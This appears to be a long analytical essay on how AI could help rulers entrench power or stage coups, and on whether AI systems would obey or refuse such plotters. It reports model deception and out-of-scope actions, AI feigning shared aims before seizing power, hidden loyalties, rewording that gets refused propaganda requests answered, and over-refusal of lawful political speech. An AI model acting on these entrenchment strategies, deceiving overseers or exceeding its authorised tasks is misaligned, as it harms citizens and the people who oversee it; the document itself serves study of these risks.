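| The leader alone uses the best systems | Far ahead of what anyone else has | Officials who allow it |
| The leader's party wins landslides through tailored messages | Superhuman at persuasion | Access to nearly every voter |
| The government watches the population | Existing models | Data from phone companies and platforms |
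| The government pursues opponents selectively in court | Roughly human-level | Prosecutors and judges who go along |
| A cyberattack, falsely blamed on a foreign power, justifies emergency powers | Probably superhuman, since foreign governments with good AI would investigate | Courts and legislators who accept the emergency |
| The leader dissolves the legislature and meets no serious opposition | Superhuman, because the scenario relies on the leader's hold over public opinion | Soldiers and police who obey |

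In the scenario, superhuman AI matters most for turning an ordinary elected leader into one with overwhelming support. Many rulers already have that support through a dominant party. Mnangagwa had the votes to change how Zimbabwe chooses its president, and Bukele's party could replace a court, so neither needed a superhuman strategist.

In a country with a strong opposition, independent courts and close elections, a leader would find it hard to stay in power without the steps that require superhuman AI. Less capable AI would provide better surveillance and more lawsuits, but the leader would still face a legislature. That would leave the leader in about the same position as Yoon in Seoul, depending on soldiers who have to decide whether to clear the legislature's building. Yoon had also sought a pretext abroad, but it didn't make his officers any more willing. Forethought recommends sharing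 advanced strategic AI with the legislature and oversight bodies so that their abilities are similar to those of the leader's lawyers and planners.

### A decade in office, or forever

Paul Biya has ruled Cameroon since 1982 and is now 93. Rulers can last for decades, but so far all of them have died or lost power. Choosing an heir is risky because the heir may not want to wait, but without one, allies have reason to start competing for the job. Hafez al-Assad of Syria spent his last years removing people who might have challenged his son Bashar. Pousadela reports that in April 2026 Cameroon's parliament brought back the post of vice-president, who would serve out the president's unfinished term but whom the president can dismiss at will.

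AI could in theory end the problem of succession. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer, though they don't claim that this is likely.

1. Human institutions drift because their members die, and successors have other aims or read the founding rules differently.
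2. A digital mind can be copied exactly and needn't age. A ruler could store a detailed account of their goals as an AI system that understands them, which is much harder to misread than a written constitution.
3. When a new situation arises, the AI officials can consult the stored original about what it would want. If an official's goals seem to have changed, the institution can restart it from an earlier copy.
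4. Copies kept in many places can check one another and repair any that have changed.
5. If no outsider is strong enough to destroy the institution, little remains that could end it.

Error correction can greatly reduce the chance that the goals will change. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted each year, and the institution restores all copies to the majority version at year's end. With a single copy, the goals would probably not survive a century unchanged. With five copies, a majority would become corrupted in about one year in 100,000, so the chance of failure over a thousand years is about 1%. With 21 copies, the chance of failure over a million years is well below one in a billion.

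These figures hold only if copies fail independently. Any misunderstanding in the original would be in every copy, and error correction would preserve it. A flaw in the software could also let an attacker change all the copies at once. The argument also takes for granted that AI officials would keep obeying, even for a few years.

The kind of lock-in that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe would require AI that can do all the relevant work at least as well as people, including defence, industry and scientific research as well as running the civil service. In principle such AI need not be superhuman at anything, but no current system is close to matching people in the physical world. That may change soon. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at more than one in three. If it leads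 to explosive technological and industrial growth, the paper predicts that many new ways of making power last will quickly follow.

A ruler who only wants to stay in office for another ten years needs none of this, but the danger is that it might become available during that time.

### States that no longer need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a way for power to become permanent without a dictator planning it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments look after citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials. The need for educated workers and motivated soldiers has historically given states a reason to build schools and extend political rights. If AI does most of the work and most government revenue comes from AI profits, that reason largely disappears. People might keep the vote while it mattered less and less, because politicians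 would depend on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what the existing ones mean.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their people. These governments can pay off the army and the elite without asking much of anyone else. Suppose taxes on people's work and spending supply 60% of a government's revenue. A general strike that halves those taxes costs the government 30% of its revenue, which few rulers could ignore for long. If those taxes supply only 6%, the same strike costs it 3%.

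Rulers of oil states have still needed people to guard palaces and run prisons, so their allies and armies could remove them. Income from AI would free rulers from that dependence only if machines also did the enforcing. It would also reach different countries at very different times. The United States and China have AI companies whose profits a government could tax, while Zimbabwe would probably be paying a foreign supplier.

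Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and describe societies that slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that the expectation of advanced AI will itself provoke movements and conflicts that could slow, redirect or reverse the process. This is a strong objection to any forecast of a smooth worldwide decline, but a weaker one for a single country whose government can already jail opposition organisers. Timing also matters, because strikes and votes work best while the state still needs the people taking part.

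### What could still bring down such a ruler

**Foreign rivals.** Only 16 of the 303 leaders in Svolik's data fell to foreign intervention, but they include rulers whom nobody at home could remove. Saddam Hussein, for example, had eliminated the threat from his inner circle by the time American troops arrived. Other states are the main obstacle to staying in power permanently, because a government would have to stay ahead of or at peace with all of them indefinitely. They are a much smaller obstacle to staying for a decade, as the mild reaction to recent term extensions suggests. A foreign AI company could withdraw its service from a government that depended on it, but a government can avoid this by running models locally, as Mali does for its surveillance platform.

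Economic failure can still bring down a ruler who has AI clerks, because they can't pay soldiers if the treasury is empty. In Romania, nearly a decade of austerity and severe shortages preceded the riots of December 1989. Nicolae Ceauşescu offered a hostile crowd higher salaries and, when that failed, ordered the security forces to disperse it. The army soon refused to keep using force, and within three days he was under arrest.

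But economic decline can take a long time to have this effect. In the earlier example, suppose revenue collapses and a rival credibly promises to restore it to $1 billion. The ruler can still keep the coalition's support for $110 million a year, so revenue would have to fall by almost 90% before the ruler could no longer afford this. Ordinary soldiers and citizens would suffer long before that, which may be why shortages so often lead to uprisings. AI that made the economy more productive would weaken this objection, but AI that only cut the cost of the civil service would hardly affect it.

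**Flattery.** People who fear a ruler tell the ruler what they think is safe. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported huge harvests that did not exist, and the state took grain from starving people. AI systems have no careers to protect, so in principle they could report more honestly. But developers have found that training AI on users' approval can make it flatter them, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too flattering. If a ruler rewarded agreement, the AI would probably learn to agree. Even an honest AI would have to rely on reports from local officials who had reasons to lie, unless it could check them against other evidence, such as satellite images of fields.

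Rulers have survived enormous mistakes, but bad information can still end a regime. An AI that gave honest advice would remove this old weakness of dictatorship if the ruler listened to it.

### The level of AI that entrenchment needs

A ruler with a dominant party and compliant courts can gain another decade in office without any AI, and Zimbabwe's amendment may turn out to be an example. Roughly human-level AI could do much of the government's paperwork, help a ruler use the law selectively and reduce the number of officials who might refuse orders. It can't replace the allies who hold legal authority or command armed people. Permanent rule would require AI that matches people at nearly all of a state's work, including its defence. It would also require a lasting advantage over foreign rivals, whether from superhuman AI or something else.

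The main obstacle to entrenchment is the ruler's own allies. The ruler needs their cooperation until AI can replace them, and they may foresee being replaced. Foreign states are also an obstacle to permanent rule, however successful the ruler is at home.

This assessment would change if a government let AI systems use legal powers, such as authorising payments, bringing charges or dismissing staff, on one person's instructions and without a named official's consent. Statutes and administrative decrees would show this. A second warning sign would be a ruler who removed several powerful allies, did not replace them with other people and was still in office a few years later. The main indicators of whether such rule could become permanent are the share of state revenue that comes from people's work and spending, and the number of soldiers and police the government still needs.

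## Whether the AI would obey, and for how long

A ruler who replaces disloyal allies with AI must be able to rely on the AI. Even a very capable system is useless to plotters if it refuses the decisive order, reports it or does something else. How much obedience they need depends on whether they are attempting a coup, subverting an election or entrenching themselves in office.

### How much obedience each route needs

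| Work | When the AI has to obey | What a refusal costs |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting messages, lawsuits or voter challenges in bulk | Most of the time | Another try |
| Matching records or reading intercepted messages | Most of the time | Gaps in the results |
| Advising officers or controlling weapons in a coup | During a few hours, without a rehearsal | Possibly the whole attempt |
| Running a civil service for an entrenched ruler | Every day for years | Little if one system refuses, a great deal if all of them do |

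Bulk work can still get done when a model refuses often. If a model turns down 40% of requests, someone who needs 10,000 letters has to make about 16,700 requests, which adds little to the cost. Much of this work also looks innocent in small pieces. Code that compares two lists of names is the same whether an honest registrar or a manipulator runs it, so a model shown only the code has no reason to refuse.

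Coup plotters would need AI systems to obey them, but they can't properly test beforehand whether the systems would. Asking an army's AI whether it would help detain the cabinet would leave a record. Plotters could watch how it handles milder orders, but a system that has followed many lawful orders may still refuse an unlawful one, as officers sometimes do.

Small risks add up over a long entrenchment. Suppose a ruler's AI has a 2% chance each year of ceasing to obey, because a new model behaves differently or somebody tampers with the old one. It then has an 82% chance of still obeying after ten years and a 55% chance after thirty. At 5% a year, those chances fall to 60% and 21%. A ruler could avoid the risk of new models by keeping an old one, but would fall further behind foreign rivals and hackers every year.

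### What the developers' rules forbid

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) set red lines for every deployment, which ruled out, among other things, using the models for persecution, mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes". The red lines don't mention coups, though the ban on helping with acts of violence would cover most of them. OpenAI added that its models did not yet fully reflect the Spec.

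OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the red lines unchanged. The order of authority is also essentially the same: OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then its other instructions, then those of the business building on the model, then the user's. A new section requires models to support human oversight, correction and shutdown, and to flag evidence that somebody has compromised that oversight.

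Anthropic addresses power grabs more directly. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Claude's refusal to serve as the check on power grabs that refusal by soldiers and officials has provided until now. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it by fair means, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, quotes a passage that compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should refuse even if Anthropic makes the request.

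That last promise is hard to enforce, because Anthropic also writes the constitution and trains the model. A critic writing for Lawfare objects that a real constitution limits the ruler to protect the ruled, which Anthropic's does not set out to do. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, notes that Anthropic can easily amend the document, though he thinks it is too early to make that difficult. Forethought observed in April 2025 that employees of AI companies can use versions of the models with few safeguards. The rules therefore restrain customers better than they restrain a company's own leaders.

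The constitution also leaves a gap where the people in charge of Claude are illegitimate. *Claude's new constitution* says Claude's first priority is not to undermine appropriate human oversight of AI. Claude may decline to take part in something as a conscientious objector. But *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* argues that what Anthropic expects of Claude under illegitimate control is "extremely unclear". A model that refuses to work for a usurper but never resists would do nothing to stop a usurper who has other models.

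### Do models refuse in practice?

The largest test so far, *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), covers 24 models, half of them American and half Chinese. Each model received 576 requests for help in gaining power or reducing someone else's, in settings from office politics to government. The models refused 3.1% of requests for power that nobody else would lose, 14.5% of requests to weaken another party, and 23.6% of requests to take another party's power for the user. They refused 41.3% of requests in this last group when the power would come from a whole society.

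The average model thus gave at least some help with nearly three-fifths of the requests to take power from a society. But the requests didn't specify a method, so a model could often suggest legitimate ones. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning, which may have changed the results. The spread between models matters more to a plotter than the average, because a plotter who can choose a model needs only one that complies. Refusal rates for power-shifting requests ranged from 1% to 35%.

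Models were also more likely to refuse power-shifting requests when the user claimed to be an AI agent, with the odds of refusal roughly doubling. This would be a minor obstacle for a ruler whose AI officials have to give each other orders, at least until the ruler's engineers retrained them.

Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models on more openly authoritarian requests in March 2026. Claude and ChatGPT resisted all the direct requests, Google's Gemini resisted most, Grok complied with half, and DeepSeek complied with nearly 80%. Hall then gave the models routine programming jobs inside software plainly written for repression or censorship. All five did almost everything he asked. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for.

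AI models did the scoring, and Hall had not yet checked their scores against human judges. The tested models are also several generations old. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* reports a later run of 20 models, in which Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none. But a high refusal rate doesn't show how well a model resists a determined user. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found that the models that refused most were not the ones whose refusals were hardest to get around.

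*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) found that a simple authoritarian instruction from the operator made 15 of 17 models promote more authoritarian views. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models on requests based on real propaganda campaigns by authoritarian states and found that most would help at least some of the time. Both results fit the "stability maintenance" case, in which rewording a refused request was enough to get the model to comply.

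Refusal can also protect the people already in power. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports that ten commercial models were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise repressive governments as to refuse to criticise other governments. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models refused to help with lawful, peaceful political activity more often when it concerned China than when it concerned other places. The models refused especially often when asked to help people organise, even in support of the government. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) describe how models routinely refuse to help people evade rules, even when the authority behind a rule is illegitimate. An entrenched ruler could therefore benefit from a cautious model that treats the ruler's decrees like any other rules.

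### A supplier that refused

A government is harder to refuse than an ordinary customer. Anthropic had a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million, but would not let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without a human decision. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* recounts that the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. According to Hall, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

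The department then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label it more typically gives to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments. The measures went well beyond ending a contract, requiring all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and barring defence contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

Two courts have since reached opposite results. In late August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for protected speech and had denied Anthropic due process. The judge set them aside and issued a permanent injunction, Techdirt reports. In Anthropic's other case, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its supply chain, Croxton (2026) reported on 25 September in *Anthropic loses legal fight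 to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The company argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

Nobody has shown that the department wanted Claude for a seizure of power, and its argument is a serious one. An elected government, unlike a private company, answers to voters and courts for how it uses force. But if AI replaces soldiers and officials, their ability to refuse orders is lost unless someone builds it into the AI. Anthropic's terms would have kept a person in the "kill chain", the series of decisions before a lethal strike. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) considers this only a partial answer. That view is reasonable,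 since the person in the chain could be a loyalist.

The one clear strength of a supplier's refusal as a barrier to a power grab is that it forced the government to make its demands where journalists and judges could see them. But the government can turn to another supplier, and each supplier that sees a competitor lose its federal business has less reason to refuse.

### Models that anyone can copy

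Open-weight models make it much easier to go elsewhere. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The developer cannot monitor how people use their copies, ban users or withdraw the model. Liu and colleagues point out that a refusal trained into the weights is in every copy, while filters that a company adds to its own service protect only that service. But users can retrain their copies, so those refusals last only as long as the user wants them to.

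The best open-weight models in December 2026 are Chinese and trail the best closed ones by some months. Epoch AI put the average gap at about three months in October 2025. If the gap is now six months, an open model would handle tasks about a third as long as the leading closed model can, because task length doubles every 3.6 months. That would be roughly 13 hours of human work instead of a 40-hour week, which is more than enough for reading messages, drafting challenges or running personas.

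So the closed models' rules delay a plotter by months when the work needs only a fixed level of skill. They protect for longer when the plotter has to outmatch opponents, because defenders who use closed models would have better AI than a plotter with an open one.

An open model also suits an entrenched ruler because no foreign company can update it, so it should behave much the same in ten years as it does today. The ruler would still depend on whoever maintains the system.

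### An AI that obeys the law

Developers could build AI that obeys the law instead of relying on each company's idea of legitimacy. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents refuse orders to break important laws, including core constitutional and criminal law, even when the orders come from the AI's owner. Otherwise, they argue, agents could become "AI henchmen" that commit crimes for a principal without the fear of prison that restrains human accomplices. They consider the requirement most important for AI that governments use, partly because officials often have legal immunity and control the police who would have to investigate them.

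Law-following AI would be a strong barrier to obvious crimes. It would not help anyone invent election returns, as Liberia's officials did in 1927, or arrest a parliament. Legislators can also debate and publish the rules it follows, which is harder with a company's view of what is ethical.

Obedience to the law is a much weaker barrier where the plotter can change the law or the judges. El Salvador's president ran for re-election in 2024 with the approval of a court whose judges his own party had appointed. An AI that followed the court would have helped him, but overruling it would have meant choosing the country's government. Even a coup can become lawful afterwards. In 1958 Pakistan's Supreme Court held that a successful coup creates a valid legal order, and it did not reject that ruling until 1972. An AI that treated the 1958 judgment as binding would have resisted the coup at first,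 then served the generals after the court ruled a few weeks later.

An AI would also have little time to judge whether an order was lawful. When Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, South Korea's constitution gave the president that power in an emergency. The Constitutional Court took four months to conclude that he had misused it, whereas an AI commanding troops would have had minutes. The question became far easier once the National Assembly voted to end martial law, because the constitution then required Yoon to lift it. Law-following AI would be more dependable under constitutions that provide such quick, public signals.

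One answer is for the AI to stop when legal authorities disagree. OpenAI's 2025 Spec has a related default of inaction when two of its most basic rules conflict. In Seoul, inaction would have helped the Assembly, as the officers' stalling did. But an army whose AI stops during any constitutional dispute would be a tempting target for a foreign enemy, which might be able to disable the AI just by starting a dispute. Forethought expects military leaders to be reluctant to let AI make such judgments at all, and warns that plotters could use AI to write justifications that other AI systems accept.

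Askell and colleagues ask Claude to bear in mind that existing laws may fail to prevent harmful concentrations of power, or may change in ways that encourage them. This covers cases like El Salvador's, but it also gives the model more discretion over political questions. OpenAI leans the other way. In a passage of the new Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, it warns against a model that "privately decides" what future society should choose. Neither approach is clearly better, since the choice depends on whether the greater danger is a tyrant who acts within the law or a model with poor political judgment.

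### The plotter's own alignment problem

Besides refusing because its developers wanted it to, an AI may disobey in ways that nobody intended, and even the leading developers can't yet rule this out. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

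OpenAI caught the problem before it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so developers can do something about such faults. But OpenAI has some of the world's best researchers, unlimited access to its own models and no need to hide what it is testing for. A plotter would usually have none of these advantages. The fault would also be more serious in a conspiracy than in an office, because an assistant that goes beyond its task might reveal the plot by emailing a general who is not part of it.

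**The case that human-level AI is controllable enough.** Plotters only need an AI that does particular jobs well enough, and governments already use AI models for surveillance despite the models' faults. People can check much of a human-level system's work, restart it when it fails and keep it away from important decisions. Such an AI would also struggle to seize power for itself because, like the plotters, it would need people to guard buildings and repair machines. Plotters launch coups even though about half fail, so a 10% chance that the AI misbehaves may not deter them.

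Checking an AI's work takes people, and conspirators would use AI to involve fewer people. Suppose ten conspirators run 100,000 AI clerks, each making 100 decisions a day. If each conspirator reads 500 decisions a day, together they check 5,000 out of 10 million, or 0.05%. If one decision in 10,000 goes against the conspirators' wishes, the clerks make 1,000 such decisions a day, and the conspirators find about one every two days. They could hire a thousand supervisors, but then a thousand more people would know about the plot. They could also use AI to check the clerks, but that fails if the checkers have the same faults.

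Misbehaving AI is also harder to overrule once it controls decisive force. People who still have the police and the army on their side can overrule an AI clerk that misbehaves, but if the police and the army are machines too, nobody is left to overrule them. Forethought suggests that plotters might unwittingly use AI that only pretends to share their aims. Their coup might succeed until the AI systems took power themselves. Obviously unreliable AI would be less dangerous in this respect, because fewer people would try to use it.

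The two arguments apply to different uses of AI. The first is convincing for clerical work, surveillance and advice, where people keep the weapons and a mistake causes delay. The second is stronger the more a plotter hands over to AI, and strongest for a coup carried out by machines or a state run without human officials. But it need not stop anyone, because a general who wrongly believes the AI is loyal will go ahead, and the country will then have to deal with both the coup and a disloyal AI.

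**Hidden loyalties.** The AI might also be secretly loyal to somebody else, such as a supplier, a foreign state or one of the ruler's own engineers. Forethought recommends that independent auditors examine the models, their training data and the training code. Auditors may still miss a hidden loyalty if they lack full access.

Elected governments can let several outside groups check their AI for hidden loyalties, and have good reason to. This is riskier for a ruler who has had the state's AI built to serve him personally, because auditors good enough to find a foreign loyalty in it would also find its loyalty to him.
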